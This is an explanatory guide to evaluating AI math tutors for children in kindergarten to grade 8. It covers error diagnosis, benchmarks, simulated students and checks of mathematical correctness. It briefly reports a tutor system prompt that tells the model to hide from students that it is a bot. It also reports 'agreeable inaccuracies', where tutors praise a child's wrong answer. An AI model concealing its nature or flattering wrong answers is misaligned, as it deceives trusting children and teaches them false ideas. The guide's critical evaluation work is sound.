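# How to evaluate AI math tutors for children in kindergarten to grade 8

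## What an AI math tutor does and what there is to test

An AI math tutor is a program that discusses a math problem with a student and tries to help the student learn from it. Most current tutors run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Their users include children in K-8, the US school years from kindergarten to grade 8 (roughly ages 5 to 14). Evaluating a tutor means finding out whether its math is right and whether a child learns from using it. Learning is much harder to establish, and most methods measure it indirectly.

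### The parts of a tutor and the children who use it

The language model is usually only part of the product. A developer adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the student does not see. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a report on a trial in UK classrooms, includes one in an appendix. The prompt tells the model to play a named mathematics tutor, write short sentences, ask one question at a time, address the student's specific misconception (a stable wrong idea that repeatedly produces the same kind of error) and not give the answer. It has slots for the current activity and the student's predicted ability. It also tells the model not to let students know that it is a bot.

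Other tutors have more parts. Khanmigo, from the nonprofit Khan Academy, has a "math agent", a second system that checks calculations. Khan Academy also gives the tutor a summary of the student's recent right and wrong answers. These parts interact in ways that are hard to predict. When the developers limited the math agent to the work the student had already done, instead of letting it finish the solution, Khanmigo gave away the answer half as often, and its math accuracy held steady. The same model with a different prompt or checker is in effect a different tutor, so evaluations should test the whole product.

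Some of these products do more than exchange text. Barshay's (2026) education column *Same researcher, opposite results* describes Goblins, a practice website that a district in Arizona rolled out to 6,000 middle schoolers in 2025-26. Teachers choose the problems, and students can type, draw on a virtual whiteboard or talk to a cartoon avatar of their own teacher. Half the students worked at least two problems a week on it, but only 6 percent used it for half an hour a week. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only around 15 percent of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it, although it averages 269,000 interactions per weekday and has had 108 million since its 2023 launch.

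Many children get help from a general chatbot instead. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17, found that 58 percent of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot and 31 percent had used an AI learning tool such as Khanmigo. Among AI users in that age group, 74 percent used AI for schoolwork. Across all ages surveyed, children who find math hard were more likely to use AI for schoolwork every week (55 percent, against 46 percent of the others). For younger children, there are only parents' reports. In a survey covered by THE Journal's *Research* (2025), 29 percent of parents of children aged 8 or under said their child had used AI for school-related learning. None of these figures is specific to math, but they suggest that an evaluator who looks only at products sold as tutors will miss much of the tutoring children get from AI.

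### One wrong sum

Suppose a child writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A tutor must do several separate tasks before it can reply well, and it can fail at any of them.

The tutor has to solve the problem: 1/2 + 1/3 = 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6. It has to detect that the child's answer, 2/5, is wrong by comparing its value with 5/6, because an answer written differently, such as 10/12, can still be correct. Then it has to find the first wrong step. With a single line of work there is only one place to look, but if the child had written 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/12, the conversion to sixths would be correct and the first error would be in the addition.

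Diagnosis, which means naming the cause of an error, is harder. A child who writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has probably added the tops and added the bottoms, treating each fraction as two separate whole numbers. The child may have carried over the rule for multiplying fractions, where working straight across is correct. Or the child may be thinking of scores, where one goal from two shots and one goal from three shots make two goals from five. These causes call for different conversations, and a tutor might tell them apart by asking, "How did you get the 5?"

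The remaining task is remediation, or helping the child overcome the error. The tutor has to choose a response (a question, a hint, a drawing, a worked example) and then phrase it for a child.

A tutor could explain that the least common denominator is 6, that 1/2 = 3/6 and 1/3 = 2/6, and that the answer is therefore 5/6. This is all true, but it leaves the child nothing to do except copy down 5/6. It also doesn't address the mistake that produced 2/5, so tomorrow the child may well answer 2/7 for 1/3 + 1/4. The tutor could instead ask whether 2/5 is more or less than the 1/2 the child started with. This shorter reply contains less mathematics, but it gives a child who can compare the two fractions a reason to doubt the answer. For a child who can't, two paper strips or a drawing would be a better start.

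A tutor can also give a correct method that the student hasn't learned yet. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) quotes a junior-high student who noticed that an AI solution used high-school material: "After I saw that I had not learned it, I stopped reading." A nine-year-old shown the general formula for adding a/b and c/d would probably stop reading too.

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, that divides a tutor's work in much the same way. It tests whether a model can solve problems, then whether it can check a student's work and locate and correct mistakes, and then how well it replies to the student. Macina and colleagues count a reply as good if it is correct, guides the student without giving the answer away, lets the student try to fix the mistake first, and does not overload the student with information.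 The worked solution above meets only the first of these criteria. The results are for models from 2024, which are now out of date, but they show that a model can solve problems well and still tutor poorly. One model specialized for mathematics solved 88 percent of the word problems, but an automatic grader rated its replies above a human teacher's only 6 percent of the time. Macina and colleagues interpret their results as a trade-off between expertise and teaching, but it can't be a strict one, because LearnLM-1.5-Pro, a model that Google trained for tutoring, solved 94 percent and won 64 percent of the same comparisons. None of the benchmark's seven tasks requires a model to identify the cause of an error, so a model could do well without distinguishing the goal-scorer from the child with the multiplication rule.

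### Why young children are a special case

An AI tutor can rely less on young children than on adults to read its replies, say what confuses them and notice when something looks wrong.

An AI tutor's reply about common denominators may be correct, kind and well judged and still have too much text for a seven-year-old to read. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), second and third graders built their own chatbots, and the researchers added a voice feature because the children were still learning to read.

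People disagree about whether children can say what confuses them. In WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, Sal Khan compared an AI tutor to a teacher who sits at the back of the room and waits for students to seek help: "Some will; most won't." His colleague Kristen DiCerbo said that "students aren't great at asking questions well". Meyer, in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, objected that this will surprise anyone who has met a small child. Meyer has a point about curiosity. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found preschoolers ask more than 76 information-seeking questions an hour. But asking why it rains is different from asking about one's own mistake. The child who wrote 2/5 would have to suspect the denominators before asking why they don't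 add. A test that uses neat, well-worded questions therefore makes the tutor look better than it would with more realistic messages, such as "I don't get it".

Checking the tutor is harder still, since a child who can't yet add fractions has no independent way to tell a right explanation from a wrong one. Children also tend to trust what machines tell them. Haber and colleagues offered 143 children aged 4 to 6 two explanations of things like how fish breathe, one credited to a voice assistant and one to another child. Most preferred the assistant's explanation, and it made no difference whether that explanation was circular. In a second experiment, with 167 children, they also preferred the assistant to a classroom teacher. The subject was science, and an experimenter read the explanations aloud, so the results are only weak evidence of how children would treat a math chatbot.

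AI tutors make mathematical mistakes, and it would be unwise to count on children, even older ones, to catch them. Children do become somewhat more discerning during the K-8 years. In *The Minds That Matter*, they began at about seven and a half to favor a robot with a "mind" over one with a "heart" on factual questions. But Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which older children, though less inclined to treat machines as people, were more likely to trust the information machines provide. In the Common Sense Media survey, only 35 percent of 9- to 17-year-olds knew that AI cannot tell true things from false ones.

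### The assistance dilemma

After a tutor has correctly diagnosed the 2/5, it must still choose how much to say. Saying too much does the child's thinking for them, and saying too little leaves them floundering or practicing the mistake. The learning scientists Koedinger and Aleven named this the assistance dilemma in 2007, in work on Cognitive Tutors, an earlier generation of software that coached students through problems step by step. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* quotes their view that it is central to the "education wars" between advocates of direct instruction and drill and advocates of letting students discover things for themselves. Koedinger and Aleven did not expect either camp to be proved right. In their view, the best level of help depends on the instructional goal and on what the student already knows relative to that goal, and researchers have to find it case by case through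 experiments.

In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues apply the dilemma to language models and give useful terms for it. Scaffolding is temporary support that makes a task manageable, such as splitting it into parts or offering a simpler version. Over-scaffolding is help that lowers the demand more than needed. Pushing for rigor means raising the demand on a student who is ready, for example by asking why a correct answer is correct. A child in the first week of fractions who answers 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3 may need a picture of two bars cut into sixths. If the child has just done ten such sums correctly, "check that one again" is enough, and the picture would be over-scaffolding. If a child answers 5/6 without effort, the tutor could ask why we don't add the denominators.

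Counting how often a tutor gives away the answer does not measure how well it teaches, since withholding answers has drawbacks too. Khan Academy learned this from Khanmigo, whose first version answered requests for solutions with questions and hints. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) reported that students in 18 Tennessee middle schools often asked it for the answer and then largely stopped using it. The redesigned version, according to Khan Academy's *Built in the Open*, offers gentle hints before a student submits an answer and more direct help after a wrong one. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but a wrong answer can come from a slip or from real confusion, and the rule alone does not distinguish them.

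### Two scores that need explaining

Macro F1 measures how well a tutor or a grader sorts things into classes. If 90 of 100 student answers are right and a tutor marks all 100 as right, its accuracy is 90 percent, even though it found none of the 10 errors. F1 is calculated for each class from precision (of the answers the tutor put in the class, the share that belong there) and recall (of the answers that belong in the class, the share the tutor put there), as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This tutor's F1 is about 0.95 for the class "right" and 0 for "wrong". Macro F1 is the plain average over the classes, here about 0.47, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

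Kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two teachers each call 80 of 100 tutor replies good and 20 bad. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 replies (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement over chance. With many categories, chance agreement is usually small, so kappa stays close to the raw agreement rate. Haber and colleagues' two coders, who sorted children's reasons into ten categories, agreed 99 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.99. A high kappa shows that graders apply a scheme consistently, but they may still miss the same problems.

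### Kinds of evidence

An evaluator can collect evidence at several distances from a real child.

| Evidence | What the evaluator does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Component test | Compares the tutor's verdict on a piece of student work with a stored answer | Whether the tutor can solve, detect, locate or diagnose |
| Single-reply rating | Has teachers or a model grade the tutor's next message | Whether the reply looks like good teaching |
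| Replay | Restarts a real transcript at a chosen moment, with a simulated student | Whether the tutor adapts over several turns |
| Live A/B test | Gives two versions of a product to different groups of real students | Whether a change alters what students do next |
| Usage study | Compares the test scores of heavy and light users | Who uses the tutor, and whether use and scores go together |
| Randomized trial | Assigns students or classes by lot to the tutor or to the usual lessons | Whether offering the tutor raises achievement |

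The tests in the upper rows are cheap and repeatable, but they don't measure learning. Replay is closer to a conversation. Zhang and colleagues take transcripts of human tutors with students in grades 2 to 7, cut them at a moment that teachers picked, and let the model continue for three messages. However, another language model plays the student, and in pilot runs these simulated students learned unnaturally easily, so an explanation of sixths that works on them may fail with a child.

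Live tests involve real children. Khan Academy's main outcome is next-item correctness, which is whether a student who has had help solves the very next problem on the same skill without it. Giving Khanmigo the student's recent history raised this by 3.4 percent across 608,000 conversations. The measure is quick and, within its limits, hard to dispute. But it covers only the same skill in the same session, so a child who has just memorized "make them sixths" could pass and be adding denominators again a few days later.

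Usage studies measure later outcomes but have trouble showing that the tutor caused them. Students who worked at least two problems a week on Goblins did better on the year-end test than similar students who used it less, but, as Barshay points out, they may have been more motivated. Random assignment removes that explanation, but the result still depends on which groups are compared. In Tennessee, researchers compared Khan Academy practice with Khanmigo available against the usual remedial work, so they measured the combined effect of the practice and Khanmigo. Isolating Khanmigo's effect would require another group that had the practice but no tutor.

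Such trials are rare. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reviewed a repository that held over 800 papers in October 2025 and found 20 with strong causal evidence, none of them a high-quality study of students in US schools. The Tennessee paper came out the following August. Macina and colleagues note that studies with learners are slow, expensive and subject to strict ethics and privacy requirements. They propose using their benchmark to decide which models are worth testing with learners.

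## Obtaining dialogues to test on

To test how a tutor responds to the child who wrote 2/5, an evaluator needs the child's side of the conversation. It can come from a transcript of real tutoring, a dialogue that a language model wrote, or a simulated student, which is a language model told to answer like a learner.

Transcripts of tutoring sessions contain errors that children really made, in their own words. They are hard to obtain because schools and tutoring companies have to protect children's privacy. An evaluator can cut a transcript off after the child's mistake and ask the AI tutor for the next message, but cannot find out how that child would have replied. Model-written dialogues avoid the privacy problem, and a developer can produce thousands of them for any grade and topic, but the student's lines are only a model's prediction of what a child would write.

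A simulated student replies to the tutor, so an evaluator can test a whole conversation. The evaluator can also test ten tutors with the same confused student, or have a tutor deliberately explain a problem wrongly, which would be unfair to a real child. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of language-model tutoring, 14 of which used simulated students.

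### MathDial and Bridge

Many later evaluations reuse two collections from 2023, MathDial and Bridge. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2023) built *MathDial* by pairing real teachers with a simulated student. To get wrong solutions, they first had ChatGPT solve 5,684 grade-school word problems 50 times each and took the most common wrong answer to each problem. They discarded problems that ChatGPT never got wrong, solutions with simple arithmetic slips, and solutions that were very short or very long, which left 1,131 problems.

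A second model then played a sixth grader who believed the wrong solution. Its instructions included one of six weaknesses that researchers have found in algebra students, such as difficulty telling which information is relevant. Ninety-one people with teaching experience chatted with this simulated student, and each conversation ended when the teacher marked the problem as solved or after ten minutes. This produced 2,861 conversations, which took about six minutes each, compared with 15 minutes in a pilot where people played both parts.

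The teachers' messages are the most useful part of MathDial because they show how people with classroom experience respond to a given error. The errors are less trustworthy because a child's mistake can appear in the collection only if ChatGPT also made it. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of confusion may be over- or underrepresented. The teachers did think most of the errors plausible for a sixth grader, and they classed about 80 percent as conceptual. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) calls MathDial "half-authentic" but also the largest known public set of one-to-one math tutoring dialogues.

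The Bridge dataset, from *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), contains excerpts from online tutoring sessions with real students. They were first to fifth graders in a school district in the southern US, mostly at schools that serve many low-income families. The tutors were novices who used stock phrases such as "That is incorrect" or "Good try". To find mistakes, Wang and colleagues searched for places where a tutor asked a question, the child typed an answer and the tutor replied with one of these phrases. They kept the last five messages up to the mistake, which gave them 700 excerpts on 120 lesson topics. Experienced math teachers then labeled each error, chose a strategy for responding and wrote a better reply.

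This search finds only mistakes that a tutor noticed and called out in a standard way, so it misses any that a novice overlooked or that a tutor met with a question such as "How did you get the 5?" Nearly every excerpt also ends in an error, so Bridge can't be used to test whether an AI tutor would wrongly correct a child who was right. The labels, such as "guess", "careless" and "right-idea", describe how well the child seems to understand, but they don't identify the misconception. Two children who wrote 2/5, one because of the rule for multiplying fractions and the other because they were thinking of goals and shots, could well get the same label.

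### KMP-Bench

MathDial and Bridge deal only with correcting errors. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces KMP-Bench, a benchmark whose dialogues span the K-8 curriculum and also include practice problems, harder follow-up questions and explanations for a confused student. AI models wrote most of the benchmark.

The work began with problems from nine existing datasets, which the researchers sorted into 11 areas of mathematics using US curriculum standards. Two models, Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-R1, checked each problem, and the researchers kept it only if both models judged it sound. This left 8,000 problems, each with a new step-by-step solution from a model. Gemini-2.0-Flash then did most of the work of writing four kinds of component for each problem:

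- two follow-up questions, the second harder than the first
- an error scenario, with a wrong solution and a correction that starts at the first wrong step
- similar practice problems at three levels of difficulty
- a short exchange in which a confused student asks what a term means, how a step works or why the method makes sense

About 6,000 problems ended up with all four. The wrong solutions came from three small, weak language models set to produce more varied output. Each solution was then rewritten in a standard step-by-step format, and the researchers discarded about 15 percent of cases because the rewriting had changed the reasoning. The remaining errors are therefore those of small models, written out in neat steps, whereas a nine-year-old often writes only a wrong answer, such as "2/5".

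Next, a model combined the components into a plan for each dialogue. Each plan specifies the tutor's persona, the gaps in the student's knowledge, what the tutor and student do in every turn, and which teaching principles (such as questioning or feedback) each tutor message should follow. Five PhD students in computer science checked the 5,910 plans and removed 451 (7.6 percent) for faults such as introducing a follow-up question before the student had solved the main problem. They also cut superfluous thank-yous and goodbyes. A model then turned approved plans into 4,600 dialogues averaging 9.3 exchanges. To make a test item, Shi and colleagues cut a dialogue just before a tutor message, had the tested tutor write that message, and used the original as the reference reply.

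The human check was fairly light. Each of the five checkers spent about 20 hours on it, or a minute per plan if each plan had one reader. Computer scientists can spot a plan that is out of order, but they aren't the best judges of what an eight-year-old would say, and the dialogues had not yet been worded when they did the check. The plans also decide in advance how well the student will do. In one, the student solves the follow-up problem correctly and then expresses more confidence.

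The student's questions can be implausible too. Shi and colleagues started with real questions from K-8 students, but in one sample they gave the model, a student asks why the sum of the first 17 terms of a sequence is 17 times the ninth term. Few eighth graders would ask this, let alone phrase it so well. A high score on KMP-Bench is better evidence that a tutor can follow a lesson plan on many topics than that it can understand a child.

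### How closely simulated students resemble children

In *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 of the teachers who had worked on MathDial. These teachers had held 35 of the conversations each, on average. Ten found the simulated students rather attentive, and eight noticed little emotion. Eight said that some of their own students give up or go quiet when they are stuck, which the simulated students did not do. Teachers also described simulated students who wrote long, technical messages, asked no questions to help them understand, gave up their own solution too readily when the teacher objected, and learned in sudden jumps. The simulated students wrote 68 percent of the words in MathDial, while students wrote 12 to 34 percent in the human conversations that Martynova and colleagues used for comparison, which came from classrooms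 and language lessons.

Yet teachers had rated 79 percent of the MathDial conversations as typical of a sixth grader. Both findings can be true, because one attentive, talkative student who accepts correction is not unusual, but a whole class of them would be, and a teacher who rates one dialogue at a time won't notice if most of the students are like this. The ratings may also partly reflect how well the lesson went, since teachers resolved the confusion in 83 percent of the conversations that they rated as typical and in only 43 percent of the others.

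MathDial's simulated student ran on a model that is now several years old. A newer study, *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026), compares simulated student messages with real ones. It used 1,911 real chats between tutors and middle schoolers on Eedi, a math learning platform. It held back 382 of the chats, had models write each next student message in them, and compared that message with the student's real one.

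GPT-4.1 gave correct answers too often when given simple instructions to behave like a student. It reproduced only about 2 percent of the real student's errors. A personality profile or a sample dialogue raised this to 3 percent. Even with a summary of how the real student had behaved in the same conversation, the model reproduced only 19 percent of the errors.

The simulated students' writing style was also wrong. Real students wrote 4 words per message on average, while GPT-4.1 with a sample dialogue wrote 11. When a tutor asked whether a student was happy to enter an answer, the real student wrote "yes", while a simulated student thanked the tutor and announced which option it would enter. Simulated students of this kind also asked for information too often and went off topic too rarely. Small models that Scarlatos and colleagues trained on the Eedi chats did better on most measures, but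 their messages were too short. They also reproduced at most 8 percent of the errors, and the students they simulated all sounded much the same.

Some mismatch between simulated and real students is unavoidable, since nobody could predict a child's next error every time, and Scarlatos and colleagues don't know how high a perfect simulation would score. But this doesn't explain why the simulated students give too many correct answers and write long messages, because those are averages over many students. A stronger model wouldn't necessarily fix these problems. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) found that strong models without guidance outperformed the average student at every grade. Telling the models to perform at a given grade level changed the results, but no combination of model and instructions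 matched real students across grades and subjects.

### When the simulated student already knows the answer

A language model told to play a child who adds denominators usually still knows how to add fractions, unlike a real child who makes this mistake. If the tutor writes "Not quite, have another look" about 1/2 + 1/3, the model may answer 5/6. An evaluator who counts this as a success is crediting the tutor with something the model could do before the conversation started.

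Adak and colleagues list this leak of competence among five hazards, along with fake confusion and a pace of learning that doesn't match real learners. All five make the tutor look better than it is. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulation's validity depends on specifying explicitly what the student knows and how the student learns. Few instructions specify this much, and some make the leak worse. MathDial's instructions have the student understand the problem and correct the solution after the teacher has asked several good questions, so the recovery is scripted and the tutor mainly affects when it happens.

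A condition without tutoring shows how often simulated students solve the final problem without being taught. The evaluator gives the same simulated student, with the same error, a conversation in which the "tutor" contributes nothing ("OK, go on"), and then sets the same final problem. Suppose 80 percent of the students solve it after real tutoring and 65 percent after the empty conversation. Only the 15-point difference can count as an effect of the teaching. The empty conversation should be as long as the real one, because every extra message gives the student another chance to try. A condition in which the tutor explains the problem wrongly also helps. If the students do just as well, they aren't responding to the content of the teaching.

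Macina and colleagues ran something close to this control. Alongside their tutor models, they tested a program that repeatedly asked "What is the next step?", whatever the student said. It got 25 percent of the simulated students to the right answer within five turns, compared with 29 percent for ChatGPT and 59 percent for the human teachers. These models are too old to be evidence about current tutors, but the comparison shows why the control matters. Without it, ChatGPT's 29 percent would look like a modest success rather than almost no improvement over a repeated question. Within ten turns ChatGPT reached 53 percent and the repeated question stayed at 25, but by then ChatGPT had told the student the answer in 32 percent of the conversations.

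Without such a control, results can be hard to interpret. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gave tutors a deliberately wrong diagnosis, and the simulated students did about as well as before. This could mean that the tutors ignored the diagnosis or that the students would have recovered anyway.

Subtracting the result of the empty conversation removes the successes that needed no teaching, but the remaining ones might not occur with a child, because a simulated student may grasp an explanation of sixths much faster than a nine-year-old would. To check, an evaluator can find places in real transcripts where a child stayed confused after an explanation, give simulated students the same explanation, and see whether they stay confused as often. Adak and colleagues use the term "interventional fidelity" for responding to teaching as a real student would, which they treat as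 separate from sounding like one. They also warn that a simulation good enough for ranking problems by difficulty may be useless for testing a tutor that teaches through questions.

### What the material leaves out

These collections contain only typed text, but much of the communication between a tutor and a young child isn't typed. The children in Bridge's sessions could record their voices and use a whiteboard, but the search kept only typed answers. Teachers in MathDial couldn't draw, and KMP-Bench is all text. None of the three can be used to test how a tutor responds to a photo of crossed-out handwriting, or to a child who says "two fives" aloud and means 2/5. They also can't be used to give a tutor credit for drawing two bars, even when that would be the best reply.

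Silence is also missing. A simulated student always answers, because the software requests a message from the model at every turn. A real child who stops typing may be thinking, stuck or out of the room, and the tutor has to decide whether to wait. Off-task talk is scarce because simulated students produce too little of it, Bridge's search selects for a question, an answer and a correction, and the people who checked KMP-Bench's plans deliberately removed small talk.

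The teachers in Martynova and colleagues' study mentioned students with dyslexia or dyscalculia, students who don't speak, and students whose first language isn't English. One thought the trouble in some MathDial conversations was understanding the question rather than doing the math, a problem common among that teacher's own students. Bridge probably includes children who were learning English, since three-quarters of the students in the sessions identify as Hispanic or Latino. But its records contain only the lesson topic, the messages and the teachers' annotations, so an evaluator can't tell whether a tutor serves these children worse than others.

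The available dialogues include very few with the youngest children. Bridge starts at grade 1, the transcripts that Zhang and colleagues replay start at grade 2, and MathDial's student is always in sixth grade. KMP-Bench has kindergarten problems, but the messages in its dialogues average 40 words, far more than most five-year-olds can read. Anyone testing a voice tutor for kindergarten will have to record new sessions.

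All the conversations are also short, with up to six messages in Bridge, ten minutes at most in MathDial, and about nine exchanges in KMP-Bench. In an hour-long session, a child gets tired, forgets what the tutor explained at the start, and may be adding denominators again by the sixth problem. A tutor that gave the same hint each time the child repeated a mistake could still do well on all three.

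## Checking that the tutor's mathematics is right

In a session, an AI tutor mostly explains why rules work, comments on the child's last line, gives hints and makes up new problems. It can make mistakes in any of these even if it solved the original problem correctly. An evaluator who gives the tutor a few hundred school problems and measures the percentage of final answers that match an answer key will miss these mistakes.

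A tutor might tell a fourth grader to multiply by 10 by "adding a zero". This rule gives the right answer for 7 × 10, but for 0.7 × 10 it gives 0.70, which equals 0.7. A test that used 7 × 10 and compared only answers would count the explanation as correct because the tutor's answer was 70.

### Right answers in faulty dialogues

Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Final Answers*, tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, first as problem solvers and then as tutors. The models are now outdated and the subject was college algebra, but the comparison shows how much a test of final answers alone can miss.

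The researchers first gave each model 110 problems from an older, rule-based tutoring program and compared its final answers with the program's. On average the models got 85.5 percent right, and the best, GPT-4o, got 97.3 percent. Evaluators then posed as students and asked each model to help with the same 30 problems without giving away the answer. Two reviewers read the resulting 150 dialogues. The final answer was right in 88.6 percent of them, but only 56.6 percent were free of errors. Of GPT-4o's dialogues, 75 percent were free of errors.

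This doesn't prove that the models were worse at explaining than at solving, because a dialogue contains many statements and any of them can be wrong. If a typical dialogue had ten replies, an error in about one reply in 18 would leave only 56.6 percent of dialogues without errors. The student still needs the whole dialogue to be correct.

The reviewers also judged 90 percent of the dialogues to be high-quality tutoring. They scored each dialogue from one to four on clarity, feedback, support, problem-solving strategies and encouragement, and counted it as high-quality if it received more than 10 points out of 20. None of the five criteria covers whether the mathematics is true, so a clear and friendly dialogue could pass with a false explanation. An evaluator who rates teaching quality needs a separate check for correctness.

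Checking a tutor's mathematics is hard because reviewers can disagree about what counts as an error. One reviewer found 22 of o1-preview's 30 dialogues fully correct, and the other found 15. Gupta and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for these judgments, but their published counts allow a value of at most about 0.76. The 56.6 percent is therefore an average of two somewhat different opinions.

### Newer and smaller models

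A frontier model of late 2026 should solve practically any K-8 problem that it reads correctly. But many products need a cheaper, faster model, and smaller models have tended to make more mistakes. One part of KMP-Bench sets a problem and then two harder follow-up questions. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered the last question correctly 84 percent of the time and GPT-4o mini 79 percent. The large version of Qwen2.5, an open model, got 82 percent, and a version a tenth of its size got 71 percent. These models are from 2024 and their scores are outdated, but the gap is a good reason to test the exact model a product uses.

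Two papers from June 2026 checked what tutors tell students, not just the tutors' answers. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) used GPT-5 to check 1,000 replies to students' mistakes for factual errors, such as misquoting a number from the problem or inventing a detail of the student's solution. Training small models on tutoring examples generally made them more factual. A second round, which trained the models to prefer the better of two replies, often improved Qwen models further but made GPT-4.1-nano less factual than it was after the first round. Developers should therefore repeat the accuracy test after retraining a model to teach better.

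The other paper, *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026), counted "agreeable inaccuracies", where a tutor affirms a student's false statement or lets it pass, such as by replying "Great thinking!" to a child who wrongly writes 2/5. The researchers think these errors occur because the aim of encouraging the student overrides the aim of being correct. Their own trained model had the lowest rate per 1,000 words but still made 40 such errors, while SocraticLM, an earlier tutoring model, made 83. A rate per 1,000 words favors wordy tutors, because padding lowers the rate without removing any errors. Errors per reply and per session are fairer measures.

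Neither paper covers models released after June. Published error rates will usually describe older products than the ones children use, so evaluators will have to measure their own tutor's error rate.

### Errors that good problem solvers still make

A model that solves every problem in the textbook can still fail in at least four ways.

| Error | Example | A way to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the child's work | A child writes 1/7 by hand and the tutor reads 1/1 | Have the tutor copy out the work before commenting on it |
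| Rejecting a correct but unusual method | For 52 − 38, a child writes 50 − 30 = 20, 2 − 8 = −6, 20 − 6 = 14, and the tutor says that 2 − 8 is impossible | Include correct solutions by several methods |
| Giving a right answer for a wrong reason | "3/4 is more than 2/3 because its numbers are bigger" | Apply the stated reason to another case, such as 3/8 and 1/2 |
| Setting an impossible practice problem | "Sam has twice as many marbles as Leo. Together they have 25. How many does each have?" | Solve the problem independently and ask whether the answer makes sense |

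Evaluators should test separately whether the tutor reads a child's work correctly, because a tutor that misreads a problem may go on to solve the wrong one correctly. *TutorBench* (Siegel, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,500 conversations in high school and Advanced Placement subjects, 56 percent of which include an image such as handwritten notes or a diagram. Its scoring separates reading the text and numbers in an image from following the reasoning there, a distinction worth copying. GPT-5, the best of 15 models, scored 55.65 percent overall. That score doesn't show how often GPT-5 misreads handwriting, because it covers all kinds of tutoring skill and the researchers kept only conversations on which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50 percent. The handwriting also wasn't that of young children, who may reverse digits, so an evaluator of K-8 tutors should collect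 real pages of children's work, including the crossings-out.

Gupta and colleagues' reviewers noted four cases in which a model reached a wrong conclusion and rejected a student's correct answer, and three in which it marked a correct step as wrong. Some of these errors came from the form of the answer, such as √4 instead of 2, or the same terms in a different order. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of feedback on university statistics exams, found feedback that failed to treat 0.30 euros and 30 cents as the same amount. A K-8 test should include equivalent answers, such as 10/12 for 5/6 and 0.5 for 1/2, and correct solutions by unusual methods. Any test of error detection should also include these cases and count each one the tutor marks wrong as a false alarm.

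The usual check of a tutor's mathematics covers only the final answer, so it can easily miss a wrong explanation when the answer is right. In *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old, 29 questions from the English curriculum for 7- and 8-year-olds. The model made mistakes on 13 of them. In four of those 13, only the explanation was wrong, so checking the answers alone would have missed the mistakes.

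### Practice problems

A tutor that writes its own practice problems has to make sure they can be solved. KMP-Bench tests problem writing by giving a model a problem with its solution and asking for two new problems, one after the other, each with a worked solution. In one version of the task, the new problems must extend the original and get harder. In the other, they must practice the same skill with different numbers or a different story. A language model then judges whether each problem is well constructed and whether its solution is correct and well explained. For the practice version, it also judges whether the new problem is suitably similar to the old one. The judge is told to fail anything that doesn't clearly pass.

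| Model | Harder follow-up problems | Similar practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 86.3% | 82.6% |
| KMP-LM-7B | 81.1% | 83.2% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 77.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 38.5% |

These are pass rates for the second problem in each pair, from models of 2024 and early 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73 percent here but answered 91 percent of the hardest follow-up questions correctly, so writing a good problem was apparently harder for it than solving one. The 73 percent is an average of the separate judgments, not the share of its practice problems that were sound. With four criteria, a model would score 75 percent if every problem failed one of them, or if a quarter of the problems failed all four and the rest were perfect. A teacher would much prefer the second outcome, provided someone could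 filter out the bad quarter.

The use of Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge is another reason for caution. Shi and colleagues found about 90 percent agreement between its verdicts and those of human experts on 300 items, but those items were tutor replies, not generated problems. The small model KMP-LM-7B, which outscored much larger models at writing similar problems, was trained on dialogues produced by the same process as the benchmark. It may have learned to write better problems, or just to write the kind that this judge scores highly.

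Evaluators can measure the share of problems that have exactly one sensible answer and a correct solution. Shi and colleagues used a similar filter when they built the benchmark, keeping a follow-up question only if most of several models solved it correctly. But agreement between solvers isn't enough. Several good models would all give 8⅓ marbles for Leo and 16⅔ for Sam. A person or a further check has to confirm that the answer is possible in the story and that a child in that grade knows enough mathematics to reach it.

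### Whether learners notice

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* distinguishes errors that students can easily spot, which mostly frustrate or distract them, from convincing wrong explanations, which "silently" teach them a wrong idea. Experiments with adults suggest that people often miss the convincing ones.
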